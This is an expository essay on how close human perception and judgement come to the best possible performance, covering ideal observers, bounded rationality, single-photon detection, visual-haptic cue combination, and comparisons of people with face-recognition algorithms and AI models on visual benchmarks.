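# How Close Human Thinking Comes to the Best Possible, Domain by Domain

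## What counts as the best possible performance

Psychologists and computer scientists often judge how well a person does a task by comparing the person's results with the best possible results. For some tasks, they can calculate the best possible results exactly from the information the task supplies and the rules of probability. For others, such as chess, nobody can calculate them, so researchers use the results of the strongest player or program so far. The gap between human performance and the best possible is the task's headroom. Headroom varies widely between tasks and also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. A person may come close to the best anyone could do with the same information but still be far behind a machine with better information.

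In laboratory studies, researchers who study seeing and moving have tended to report that people do about as well as possible. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, quote several such statements, including one from 2004 that human perceptual computations are "Bayes' optimal". Researchers who study judgement report the reverse. From the early 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky catalogued systematic errors in how people reason about probability and make choices, and attributed them to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that often work but sometimes mislead. For instance, when people guess a stranger's occupation from a short description, they neglect how common each occupation is. In 2006, researchers who had turned gambles into pointing tasks remarked that their participants were "often indistinguishable from optimal", in contrast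 to the "grossly sub-optimal" participants in economic experiments. Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, quote the remark and see few reasons why people should be good at one kind of decision and bad at the other.

### Priors, evidence and the ideal observer

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. Two bus routes, the 10 and the 16, share a stop, and three of every four buses are 10s. A passenger who knows this should put the chance that the next bus is a 10 at 75%. This is the passenger's prior, their belief before seeing the evidence. The bus then approaches through thick fog, and the passenger reads its number as 16. In this fog, the passenger reads the number correctly 70% of the time, whichever bus it is.

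Suppose 400 buses come through this fog, 100 of them 16s and 300 of them 10s. The passenger would see "16" on 70 of the 16s and 90 of the 10s. So when the number looks like a 16, the chance that it is one is 70 in 160, or about 44%, and the bus is still more likely to be a 10.

What the passenger should do is a separate matter, because it depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that missing a 16 means a wait of 30 minutes, and that stopping the wrong bus wastes one minute. Letting the bus go by then costs about 13 minutes on average, and waving it down costs about half a minute. The passenger should wave, while believing that the bus is probably the wrong one. This is a Bayes-optimal choice: it combines the prior with the evidence by the rules of probability and then takes the action that does best on average. Rahnev and Denison write the general rule as choosing the action *a* that makes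 the following sum as small as possible:

sum over all possible states *s* of: likelihood(*s*) × prior(*s*) × cost(*s*, *a*)

The likelihood of a state is the probability of getting this evidence if that state were true, here 0.7 for a 16 and 0.3 for a 10.

An ideal observer is a theoretical decision-maker that applies the rule without error. If the task is to name the bus, the ideal observer in this fog answers "10" every time, because the 10 is still more likely even after a glimpse of "16", and it is right 75% of the time. Nobody with only this timetable and this view can do better on average, so the remaining 25% is irreducible uncertainty. The ideal observer relies less on the prior when the evidence is better. In thinner fog, where the passenger reads the number correctly 90% of the time, it goes by the glimpse and is right 90% of the time.

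### Two ways of marking the same performance

A passenger who ignores the timetable and always trusts the glimpse is right 70% of the time in the thick fog. The ideal observer is right 75% of the time, so the passenger achieves 93% of the best possible score. A researcher who judges by score would call that close to optimal, while one who judges by reasoning would call it a clear case of neglecting the prior, the same error people make about occupations.

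People seem to come closer to the best possible in perception and movement than in judgement partly because researchers score the two differently. Jarvstad and colleagues point out that researchers studying perception and movement usually measure how close a person's score comes to an ideal agent's, while those studying judgement usually test whether the person breaks a principle of rational choice, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. In pointing experiments, people also get many attempts with feedback, while in a typical judgement experiment they get one attempt, with the probabilities printed on paper. Researchers also assume that the ideal agent in pointing experiments has the same unsteady hand as the participant, so the comparison measures only how well the person chose where to aim. Jarvstad and colleagues think it is premature to rank perception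 and movement above higher thought.

Researchers often build human limits into the ideal, which is useful for some purposes. *The Bayesian boom* describes a cycle in which researchers compare people with an ideal observer, add a human limit to the ideal, and compare again until the two correspond closely. This helps them find out what the limits are, but each limit added to the ideal also reduces the measured gap. In an extreme case from Rahnev and Denison, an observer shuts her eyes and answers at random, and her decisions are optimal given the information she has let in. They conclude that optimality has meaning only relative to stated assumptions, and would like their field to build detailed models of what people do instead of asking whether people are optimal. That seems right for explaining perception. Measuring how far people fall short of the best possible performance still requires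 an ideal, though, so their argument is a reason to state exactly which limits and assumptions it includes.

The evidence that human perception is near-optimal is weaker than popular claims suggest. Much of it comes from tasks with two possible answers. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments with more than two possible answers and found that people lose most of the information in their sensory representation before it reaches the decision. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that a person may follow the Bayesian strategy but carry it out imprecisely, so evidence that people reason in a Bayesian way does not establish that they do as well as possible.

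These points explain only part of the puzzle. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, found both kinds of result within one task. They showed people a ring of eight striped patches and asked whether the average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of horizontal. They made the task harder by either fading the stripes or varying the tilts more, and each change lowered accuracy by about 12%. On half of the trials, a cue indicated the likelier answer and was right 75% of the time. An ideal observer would rely on the cue more whenever its own evidence got worse. Participants did so when the stripes were faint, but when the tilts varied more they relied on the cue less than in the easy condition and were overconfident. Herce Castañón and colleagues infer that people allow for noise in their senses but are unaware of the noise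 their own minds add when combining several pieces of information. The groups were small, with about 20 people in each of the main experiments, and the task tested a single kind of judgement. Still, differences in task or marking cannot explain this result.

### Three distances

The ideal observer has unlimited computation. This hardly matters for naming a bus, which takes trivial arithmetic, but it matters a great deal in chess. Both players can see the whole board, so a person falls short of perfect play because it requires calculation that no computer could finish. It is therefore useful to distinguish three gaps: between a person and the ideal observer with the same information and unlimited computation, between a person and the best method with the same information and the same computation, and between a person and a machine with more of both.

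**Unlimited computation.** In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave a compact definition of the unlimited standard. Let an agent function *f* be any rule that assigns an action to everything the agent has perceived so far, and let *V*(*f*, *E*) be the expected utility of following that rule in a set of environments *E*. Then

perfectly rational agent = the *f* with the highest *V*(*f*, *E*), out of all possible agent functions

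The formula doesn't account for the machine that has to produce the actions. Russell and Subramanian observe that a chess program built to find the right move may take 10^50 times too long, and so would lose on time. People fall short of perfect chess partly because they make poor use of the thinking they can do, and partly because they can't do enough of it.

**The same computation.** The economist Herbert Simon had complained of this in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's call for a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacities that organisms actually have. Simon's own proposal was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good suggested instead that an agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation. Russell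 and Subramanian read this as choosing the best deliberation for each decision, and object that working out the best deliberation takes time as well, often more than the original problem did. Their remedy is to stop optimising single decisions and optimise the program that makes all of them:

bounded-optimal agent = the program *l* with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), out of all programs that machine *M* can run

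A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, and at least one of those must have the best expected results under tournament rules. If the standard is the best that any program on the machine can do, then some program must meet it, which is not true of perfect rationality.

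Which program is best depends on the time available. Three decision procedures from the same paper have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and need two, five and seven seconds, respectively. With a deadline at six seconds, the 0.5 procedure is best, because the 0.7 procedure doesn't finish in time. With a deadline at ten seconds, the 0.7 procedure is best. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, the 0.7 procedure finishes three times in ten, for an average quality of 0.21, while the 0.5 procedure finishes half the time, for an average of 0.25. An observer who saw only the quality of the answers might think it was a mistake to use the 0.5 procedure.

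Bounded optimality is hard to apply in practice because, outside simple cases, nobody knows which program is best. Researchers can prove that a person falls short of the best program by finding a better method that uses no more computation, but they can seldom prove that a person has reached it.

The best possible performance also depends on how much of the machine is held fixed. Russell and Subramanian fix the whole architecture, which for a human means the brain, with its particular memory and elementary operations. A standard that fixes less is compute-optimal inference, the best conclusions that any method could reach from the same information with a fixed amount of computation. The best program for a brain might do much worse than a very different design that uses the same amount of computation, so someone could make excellent use of a human brain and still be far from compute-optimal.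 Measuring how far requires an estimate of how much computation a brain does, and such estimates are uncertain.

Machine-learning researchers use "compute-optimal" in another sense. The computation needed to train a language model, a program that predicts text, is proportional to both the number of its adjustable parameters and the amount of training text. In their sense, a model is compute-optimal if its balance of parameters and text gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of computation. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, also count the computation used to run the model. A small model can make many attempts with the computation a large model uses for one, so the best choice shifts to smaller models trained on far more text. *Inference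 Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the phrase "compute-optimal inference" for the trade-off between model size and the amount of text the model generates. These uses all concern how to divide computation within one family of systems, whereas the standard that matters for human headroom allows any method.

### Charging for thought

A person with a spare hour does not usually spend it all on choosing a sandwich, because thinking has a cost even when no deadline presses. Russell and Subramanian prove that where each second costs a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, carry this idea over to people. For a brain *B* in a given situation,

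resource-rational heuristic = the *h* with the highest [expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking], out of all heuristics that *B* can carry out

The burden of using a heuristic depends on how long it runs, how much of the mind it occupies, and what else the person could have done with that time and attention. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and can choose one of seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble is above $5, taking it without looking at the other five may forgo some money but still be the better policy once the effort of looking is counted. People don't need to work out this trade-off themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly solved it in advance and left people with simple rules.

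This could answer the puzzle about perception and judgement, since some of the catalogued errors may reflect a good trade between accuracy and effort. Lieder and Griffiths argue this for a range of biases in decision-making. But the effort that thinking takes is hard to observe, and a theorist who can assume any amount of it can explain almost any error as a good trade. Rahnev and Denison raise a version of this worry, writing that once boredom, time and metabolic energy count as costs, the logic leads to a cost function spanning our entire evolutionary history, which nobody can specify.

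The theory can be tested where researchers can measure the time and effort that thinking takes. In experiments where people earn points for quick judgements about moving dots, researchers can calculate the best balance of speed and accuracy. According to work that Lieder and Griffiths review, people in these experiments gather too much evidence before deciding. They fall short of a standard that already accounts for time, and they do so by thinking too much, contrary to the common view that people think too little. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the equation more as a tool for building models than as a standard for judging people.

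A person can also be resource-rational and still have plenty of room to improve. Being resource-rational means that more thinking would not have improved the person's answer enough to justify the time and effort. A machine that can do the same thinking with almost no time or effort should do more of it, and would get better answers.

### A machine with more of both

At the bus stop, 75% is the best anyone can do by looking through the fog. A machine with a radio link to the bus depot could get the number without reasoning any better than the passenger, so its advantage would not count against the passenger's reasoning.

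*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages digital systems can gain over people as computers improve. They can take in several books in seconds, think faster or in parallel, and hold far more in working memory. Their operators can copy them with everything they have learned, and the copies can share experience directly. Some of these advantages increase the computation behind an answer and others increase the information, so a single contest between a person and a machine rarely shows whether computation or information made the difference.

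This comparison also has a theoretical limit in AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that, by construction, has the highest possible average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approach its performance. It is not much help as a ceiling for particular tasks because, as Genewein and colleagues note, a more specialised method may beat it on a given set of tests.

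### Two reasons why headroom can be small

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, distinguish two situations in which even an unlimited intelligence could do little better than people.

People can achieve the best possible performance on some tasks because the tasks are easy. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, and a careful adult can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon. No machine, however powerful, can then beat that adult.

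A person can also match the best possible performance because the task has a low ceiling. Someone who guesses the toss of a fair coin is right half the time, and so is any machine with the same information. The person has reached the ceiling without mastering anything. That ceiling can depend on the information available. A machine that filmed the coin leaving the thumb might predict the landing better than chance, but no extra sensor would help anyone beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses.

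Heninger and Johnson attribute many low limits on performance to chaos, in which small uncertainties about a system's present state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, halving the error in the initial measurements adds only two days of useful forecast each time, and quantum effects eventually prevent further gains in precision. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of detailed weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the place do better. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, although whether the brain as a whole behaves chaotically is an open question.

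Even when the best possible performance on one question is poor, it may be better on a related question. For example, we can predict that about half of a thousand fair coin tosses will be heads, though no one can predict a single toss better than chance. Similarly, the long-run statistics of simpler chaotic systems are often predictable when their exact course is not, and a more capable forecaster may still find patterns in those statistics that people have missed.

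### Whose performance counts as human

"Human level" may refer to an average person, the best expert, or an organisation, and the gap between human performance and the best possible can vary greatly depending on which is meant. Most adults cannot prove a new theorem, while a specialist can prove some and a research field can prove a great many in ten years.

Genewein and colleagues use both ends of this range. They define "human-level" artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A system that matched individual experts in every field but did not surpass them would fall in between. They also limit the imagined experts to the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable, and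 without a limit the experts could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the task.

Even "the average person" is ambiguous, since the average of many people's answers can be better than a typical person's. Rahnev and Denison report that when people judge which of two ways a pattern leans, the group usually shows almost no bias towards either answer. But when they reanalyzed data from 17 individuals who had each done such a task on four days, they found a significant bias one way or the other in 57 of the 68 sessions.

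## Seeing faint signals and combining sight with touch

Vision suits this kind of measurement well because physics limits how much information a flash of light can carry. Light arrives in indivisible units called photons, so no observer can detect less than one. Researchers can also calculate how an ideal observer would perform on somewhat more complex tasks, such as spotting a pattern in visual noise or judging the height of a ridge. They can't do this for photographs of faces and everyday scenes, where the best evidence about the highest possible performance comes from machines.

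### Detecting a few photons

In 1942 the biophysicist Selig Hecht and his colleagues Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne published the classic measurement of the faintest light people can see. Their observers sat in the dark until their eyes reached full sensitivity, then reported whether they saw brief, dim flashes. They saw a flash 60% of the time when between 54 and 148 photons reached the front of the eye. Many photons never reach the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and others pass through it without effect. The researchers estimated that the retina absorbed only 5 to 14 photons. These fell on a patch of about 500 rods, the cells used for night vision, so two photons would rarely have hit the same rod. A single rod must therefore be able to respond to a single photon.

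The relationship between a flash's brightness and the chance of seeing it also indicated that observers needed only a few photons. The number of photons varies between flashes of the same nominal brightness, following the Poisson distribution. If an observer needs six absorbed photons and sees a particular flash half the time, halving the brightness should cut the rate to about 7%, and doubling it should raise the rate to about 97%. If one photon were enough, the same changes would give 29% and 75%, a much shallower curve. The measured curves were steep, and implied that observers needed about five to seven photons. According to *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, later experiments confirmed that the number is typically below ten, arriving within about 0.3 seconds, which puts the eye in the same class as the best man-made light detectors.

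Observers may need several photons to detect a flash, even though a rod can respond to one, because rods also respond occasionally when there is no light. Someone who reported a flash every time a rod responded would report many that never happened. A yes-or-no answer therefore depends on both what the observer can sense and how willing they are to say yes.

Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, avoided both this problem and the variation between flashes by using a crystal that turns an incoming photon into a pair. When a camera detected one of the pair, they knew the other was on its way to the observer. Three men in their twenties took part, each sitting in a light-proof chamber with his head held still by a bite bar. On every trial they heard two sounds about 0.8 seconds apart, chose which of the two moments had contained the light,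 and rated their confidence. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

Most trials contained no photon, because a source bright enough to send one every time would often have sent two. Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 passed the test for a single photon. The men chose the right moment in 51.6% of these, with a standard error of one percentage point. This result just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.0545). When they gave their highest confidence rating, they were right 60% of the time, which guessing would very rarely produce.

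The men's score of 51.6% should be compared with a maximum of about 53%. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that, after losses in the equipment and the eye, only about 6% of these photons produced a signal in the retina. An observer who caught every one of those signals would still have to guess on the other trials. They also compared the men with an ideal detector limited only by the eye's losses and the rods' false alarms, and found the men's results plausible for such a detector. They conclude that the later stages of the visual system and the brain lose little of the signal from the rods.

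The evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. None of the three men beat chance significantly on his own, even after as many as 20 sessions of about two hours, so the result depends on pooling their answers. They did better, at 56%, when another photon had arrived within the previous ten seconds. After longer gaps, only their most confident answers beat chance. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* cites another experiment with a single-photon source, in which people reportedly detected hardly any single-photon responses. One retinal pathway removes almost all such weak signals, which could explain the result. Estimates of the smallest number of rod responses that people can detect range from a few to several tens, and they depend on models that the data do not constrain well.

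### Efficiency

To compare people with an ideal observer across different tasks, researchers convert scores into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose that an image containing a faint target produces a stronger internal response, on average, than an image without one, and that both responses vary from trial to trial. Then d′ is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. It is zero for someone who is guessing. Efficiency compares the person's d′ with the ideal observer's:

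efficiency = (d′ of the person ÷ d′ of the ideal observer)²

Squaring the ratio turns it into a share of the information, because d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent pieces of evidence, so four times as much evidence doubles d′. A person with an efficiency of 25% has half the ideal observer's sensitivity and does as well as an ideal observer using only a quarter of the evidence. The person may still score respectably. In a two-interval task like the one in the photon experiment, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 is right 92% of the time, and a person with a d′ of 1 is right 76% of the time.

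Efficiency also depends on whether one counts all the light that reaches the front of the eye or only the light that the rods absorb. Hecht's observers did poorly by the first measure, because only about a tenth of the light reaching the eye had any effect on the rods, but much better by the second.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by adding noise to the picture, such as random specks like those on an untuned television. If the specks are strong enough, they drown out the noise inside the eye, and the experimenter knows exactly how much information the picture contains. Arthur Burgess, Robert Wagner and colleagues used this method in *Efficiency of Human Visual Signal Discrimination* (1981). With simple patterns whose shape and position they knew in advance, observers reached efficiencies above 50%, which is fairly close to the best possible for a biological system with noisy parts.

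People use much less of the information in a written word. Denis Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore reported in *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition* (2003) that efficiency is inversely proportional to word length, so people read a six-letter word half as efficiently as a three-letter one. An ideal reader would pool faint evidence from the whole word. If the only candidates were "the", "and" and "was", hints of a tall first letter and a rounded last one could together identify "the", even if neither letter was legible alone. But people can read a word only if each letter is clear enough to identify separately, even when they know the word must be one of five very common ones. Adult readers still have this limit after practice on something like a billion letters.

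### Weighing one sense against another

A person who looks at an object while holding it has two estimates of its size, neither of them exact. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average, in which sight gets a weight *w* and touch gets the rest:

combined estimate = *w* × (estimate by sight) + (1 − *w*) × (estimate by touch)

Let σ<sub>V</sub> and σ<sub>T</sub> be the standard deviations of the errors that vision and touch make. If these errors are independent, the combined estimate has the variance

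*w*²σ<sub>V</sub>² + (1 − *w*)²σ<sub>T</sub>²

To find the best weight, differentiate this with respect to *w* and set the result to zero. That gives *w*σ<sub>V</sub>² = (1 − *w*)σ<sub>T</sub>², and so

*w* = σ<sub>T</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>T</sub>²)

smallest possible variance = σ<sub>V</sub>²σ<sub>T</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>T</sub>²)

Each sense gets a weight equal to its share of the total reliability, where a sense's reliability is one divided by its variance. The resulting weighted average is also the Bayes-optimal estimate when the errors follow a bell curve and the person has no prior reason to expect one size over another.

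Suppose vision has a standard deviation of 1 mm and touch has one of 2 mm. Vision then gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. If the object looks 54 mm high and feels 59 mm high, the best estimate is 55 mm. The combined variance is 0.8 mm², so the standard deviation is about 0.89 mm, better than either sense alone. Weighting the senses equally would give about 1.12 mm, which is worse than using vision alone.

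In this example, combining the senses optimally cuts the standard deviation by only 11% compared with vision alone, so someone who ignored touch would still look close to optimal. The formula is easier to test when the two senses are about equally reliable, because combining them cuts the standard deviation by 29%. An even better test is to change the reliability of one sense and see whether the person's weights change with it.

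Ernst and Banks (2002) took that approach in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* ("haptic" means by touch). Their observers judged the height of a simulated ridge. They looked into a mirror that reflected a three-dimensional computer image of the ridge, and reached under the mirror with the right hand, where two motorised devices pushed back against the thumb and index finger as a solid ridge would. Ernst and Banks could therefore make the ridge look one height and feel another. They could also make vision less reliable by scattering the dots in the image towards and away from the viewer.

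They began by measuring each sense separately. Observers saw or felt two ridges in turn and chose the taller. They could reliably tell the ridges apart by touch when the heights differed by about 8.5% of the 55 mm average. By sight, they needed a difference of about 4% with a clear image and about 20% with the noisiest one. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations in the formula, which therefore predicts that vision should have a weight of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

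In the main experiment, the observers saw and touched the ridges at the same time. One of the two ridges was consistent, looking as tall as it felt, while the other looked up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt. Ernst and Banks found the height at which the consistent ridge seemed equal to the conflicting one. If this height was close to the visible height of the conflicting ridge, the observer was relying mainly on vision. As the image got noisier, the matching height moved from the seen height towards the felt height, by about as much as the formula predicts. The observers' precision with both senses was also close to the prediction. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have reset the weights within each one-second presentation.

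This is strong evidence of good weighting because Ernst and Banks fixed their predictions in advance from separate measurements. But it comes from very few people; Ernst and Banks thank four observers by name in their acknowledgements. The seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%, and Ernst and Banks expected that people might disregard one sense if the difference were larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that the nearly optimal results came from objects that people saw and felt in the same place.

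The calculation may also be easy for a brain. Ernst and Banks suggest that each sense could have nerve cells that respond most strongly to different heights. A clear image would produce a sharp peak of activity around one height, and a noisy image a broad hump. Multiplying the patterns from sight and touch, height by height, gives a peak in the right place without separately calculating variances or weights.

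### Eight kinds of suboptimal decision

The ridge experiment became a standard example of optimal perception, and Rahnev and Denison wrote their review partly to show how much that example leaves out. They sort the evidence into eight kinds of decision and find that people depart from the best strategy in all eight.

| Decision | Best strategy | What people often do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two stimuli | Lean towards neither when both are equally likely | Keep a lasting personal bias towards one |
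| Keeping a steady standard | Judge each stimulus on its own evidence | Drift towards the previous answer |
| Adjusting to odds and rewards | Shift towards the likelier or better-paid answer | Shift in the right direction, but too little |
| Trading speed for accuracy | Stop when more time would cost more than it earns | Take too long, especially on hard items |
| Rating confidence | Match confidence to the chance of being right | Overrate themselves on hard tasks and underrate themselves on easy ones |
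| Doing two related tasks | Gain 41% in sensitivity from seeing both alternatives instead of one | Usually gain less |
| Combining cues | Weight each cue by its reliability | Misweight some cues, or do no better with two than with one |
| Other judgements, including illusions | Allow correctly for context and past experience | Feel the smaller of two equal weights as the heavier |

Several of the entries on combining cues are directly relevant to the ridge result. People can treat vision as more reliable than it is when they locate an event by sight and sound, and can give it too little weight when they judge texture by sight and touch. Children do not combine the senses optimally until the age of about ten. Rahnev and Denison suspect that the literature overstates how well people do, because researchers in this area usually hope to find optimal behaviour and may underreport failures. The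 successes tend to come from trained observers who complete many trials with cues that nearly agree.

The list shows how widespread suboptimal decisions are, but not how much they reduce accuracy. Suppose one of two patterns appears three times as often as the other, and an observer's d′ is 1. The best strategy gives 77.7% correct answers. An observer who makes only half the best adjustment for the odds, the third failing in the table, still gets 76.0%. Rahnev and Denison mention this small difference as one possible reason for the error, since an observer can hardly learn the best adjustment from feedback if nearby ones give almost as many correct answers.

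Other failures have more serious consequences. Doctors looking for tumours and airport staff looking for weapons must find targets that are rarely there, and in studies of such searches both groups miss too many of them. Their eyesight is good enough to find more. In two studies, people searched longer and missed fewer targets after a practice run in which targets were common and the researchers told them how they had done.

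The journal printed Rahnev and Denison's review with 27 commentaries, several of which defended optimality as a working assumption. In *Credo for optimality*, Stocker distinguishes an ideal observer, limited only by the information it receives, from an optimal observer, which also has internal limits. Stocker thinks it is too early to say whether people are optimal in the second sense, because researchers have only begun to identify those limits. One example is judging the tilt of a line. People see some tilts more often than others, so a simple Bayesian model predicts that their judgements will be biased towards the common tilts, but they are often biased away from them. Stocker and a colleague found that these errors are optimal if the brain has limited resources for representing tilt and devotes most of them to the common tilts. The same model led them to a new law relating the bias in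 a judgement to its precision.

In another commentary, Christopher Summerfield and Vickie Li agree that "optimal or suboptimal?" is a badly posed question, and want to know why the distortions occur. They see the distortions as side effects of coding information efficiently rather than faults. A third commentary reports that people come close to the highest possible rate of reward when the task depends on timing, but not when they must adapt to changes in how clear the signal is.

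Much of this disagreement is about how to explain perception and matters less for measuring headroom. If people misjudge tilts because their brains have limited resources, their judgements may be the best a brain can make, but a machine with more resources could do better. Critics also complain that a theorist with enough freedom to choose priors and costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Stocker's ideal observer has no internal limits, which gives the theorist less of that freedom.

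### Imprecise inference

Errors in perception do not always come from the senses. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) designed a task to find out where they arise. Participants saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three a second. All the cards in a sequence came from one deck, and participants had to say which. The simpler version used two decks, one with tilts centred on 45 degrees clockwise and the other on 45 degrees anticlockwise. The tilts within each deck varied so widely that a single card was weak evidence. An ideal observer would score each card by how strongly it favoured one deck over the other, add up the scores, and choose the deck the total favoured.

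A participant can go wrong by misperceiving the tilts, by misjudging the evidence or adding it up wrongly, or by picking the wrong answer. Errors in picking the answer should add the same amount of variability however many cards there are, but the variability in people's choices grew steadily with the number of cards. Misperception alone could account for this growth only if people needed a difference of about 19 degrees to tell two tilts apart. In a second experiment, a tone on half the trials told participants to ignore the sequence and judge only the last card, and on those trials they needed a difference of only 2.4 degrees.

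When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted sensory errors, inference errors and errors in selecting the answer together, they attributed 89% of the excess variability in the first experiment to inference, and 96% in the second. In the first experiment, inference errors led people to depart from the ideal observer's choice on 13% of trials, compared with 2% for sensory errors and 3% for selection errors.

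The inference errors might have been systematic, for example if people always gave too much weight to the latest card. *Noise in Cognition*, a review of this research, raises the possibility that deterministic calculations produce such inefficiencies. Drugowitsch and colleagues had tested for this in a third experiment, in which they secretly showed each sequence twice, at different points in the session. A person with a fixed bias should make the same choice both times, while a person whose calculations are imprecise will sometimes choose differently. They found biases towards recent cards and towards tilts close to vertical or horizontal, but all the biases together explained only about a third of the shortfall, and the rest was random. They estimated that this imprecision alone destroyed about 30% of the information in each card.

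A later categorisation task showed a similar loss. In *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart calculated that optimal inference would be right 87.0% of the time, even after allowing for errors in what people saw. Their participants were right 76.9% of the time. Herce Castañón and colleagues found with their rings of striped patches that people don't allow for this kind of noise when they decide how far to trust their own judgement.

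These results fit with the ridge experiment better than they first appear to. Observers in that experiment combined two simultaneous cues to one height, whereas the card players had to interpret and add up as many as 16 cards in a row, and the imprecision built up with every card. The arithmetic is trivial, and a cheap computer that received the tilts as people see them would make almost none of these errors, so the room for improvement here has little to do with a lack of computing power.

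### Faces, retinas and everyday scenes

Nobody can write down the ideal observer for photographs of faces, because nobody can state the probability of every image a given face might produce. But if a machine outperforms people on the same photographs, the photographs must contain information the people did not use.

In 2018 P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave people and face-recognition algorithms 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked how likely each pair was to show the same person. They scored the answers by the probability that a matching pair gets a higher rating than a non-matching one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Students had a median score of 0.68. "Super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces, had 0.83, and forensic examiners, who compare faces for a living, had 0.93. The best algorithm from 2015 equalled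 the students, and the best from 2017 scored 0.96. Averaging the 2017 algorithm's ratings with those of a single examiner typically gave a perfect score, which means that each had used information the other missed.

Algorithms have improved greatly since then. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's ongoing tests, the best algorithms miss fewer than 1% of matches between good-quality photographs of the same person when set to wrongly match about one in a million pairs of different people. Ordinary adults get about one pair in ten wrong on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which the two photographs are clear, full-face and taken minutes apart. The two tests use different photographs, so their error rates don't give an exact ratio, but the gap is far too large for the photographs to explain. The gap applies only to strangers' faces, since people recognise familiar faces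 much more reliably.

Eye doctors have examined retinal photographs for generations to look for disease, without knowing that the images could reveal a patient's sex. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network trained on images from 284,335 patients could tell men from women with a score of 0.97 on the same scale as the face test. It also estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average and predicted blood pressure and smoking, though less well. Doctors were near chance at identifying a patient's sex, a task that can be done almost perfectly. Some of that gap reflects training more than eyesight, because no doctor had ever practised on hundreds of thousands of retinas labelled with the patient's sex.

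Machines still make mistakes on images that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 elementary questions, some text-only and some with pictures. One picture question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a scene have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

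Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is even more selective. It collected visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that models already answered easily, which left 2,876. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of these within three tries, but only 27.5% of those that involved counting. The human score is 100% by construction, so the test can't show how often people beat models in general. It does show that there are many simple visual questions that people answer correctly and the best models often miss. These failures seem to begin with seeing. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which sorts 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause, 53% came from misreading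 what was visible in the image and 41% from misjudging what it implied, such as a hidden quantity or an earlier event. Faulty logic accounted for only 5%.

The models are already ahead of people on some spatial judgements. *FlowBench* (2026) tests questions about where objects are in relation to each other, including how a movement would change the answer. On relations such as which object is closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions that depend on a threshold distance, such as how many objects are near another, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the margins are approximate. People often erred by answering as if nothing had moved, and when a movement changed which object was in front, they were right only 54% of the time.

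## Pointing and reaching under uncertainty

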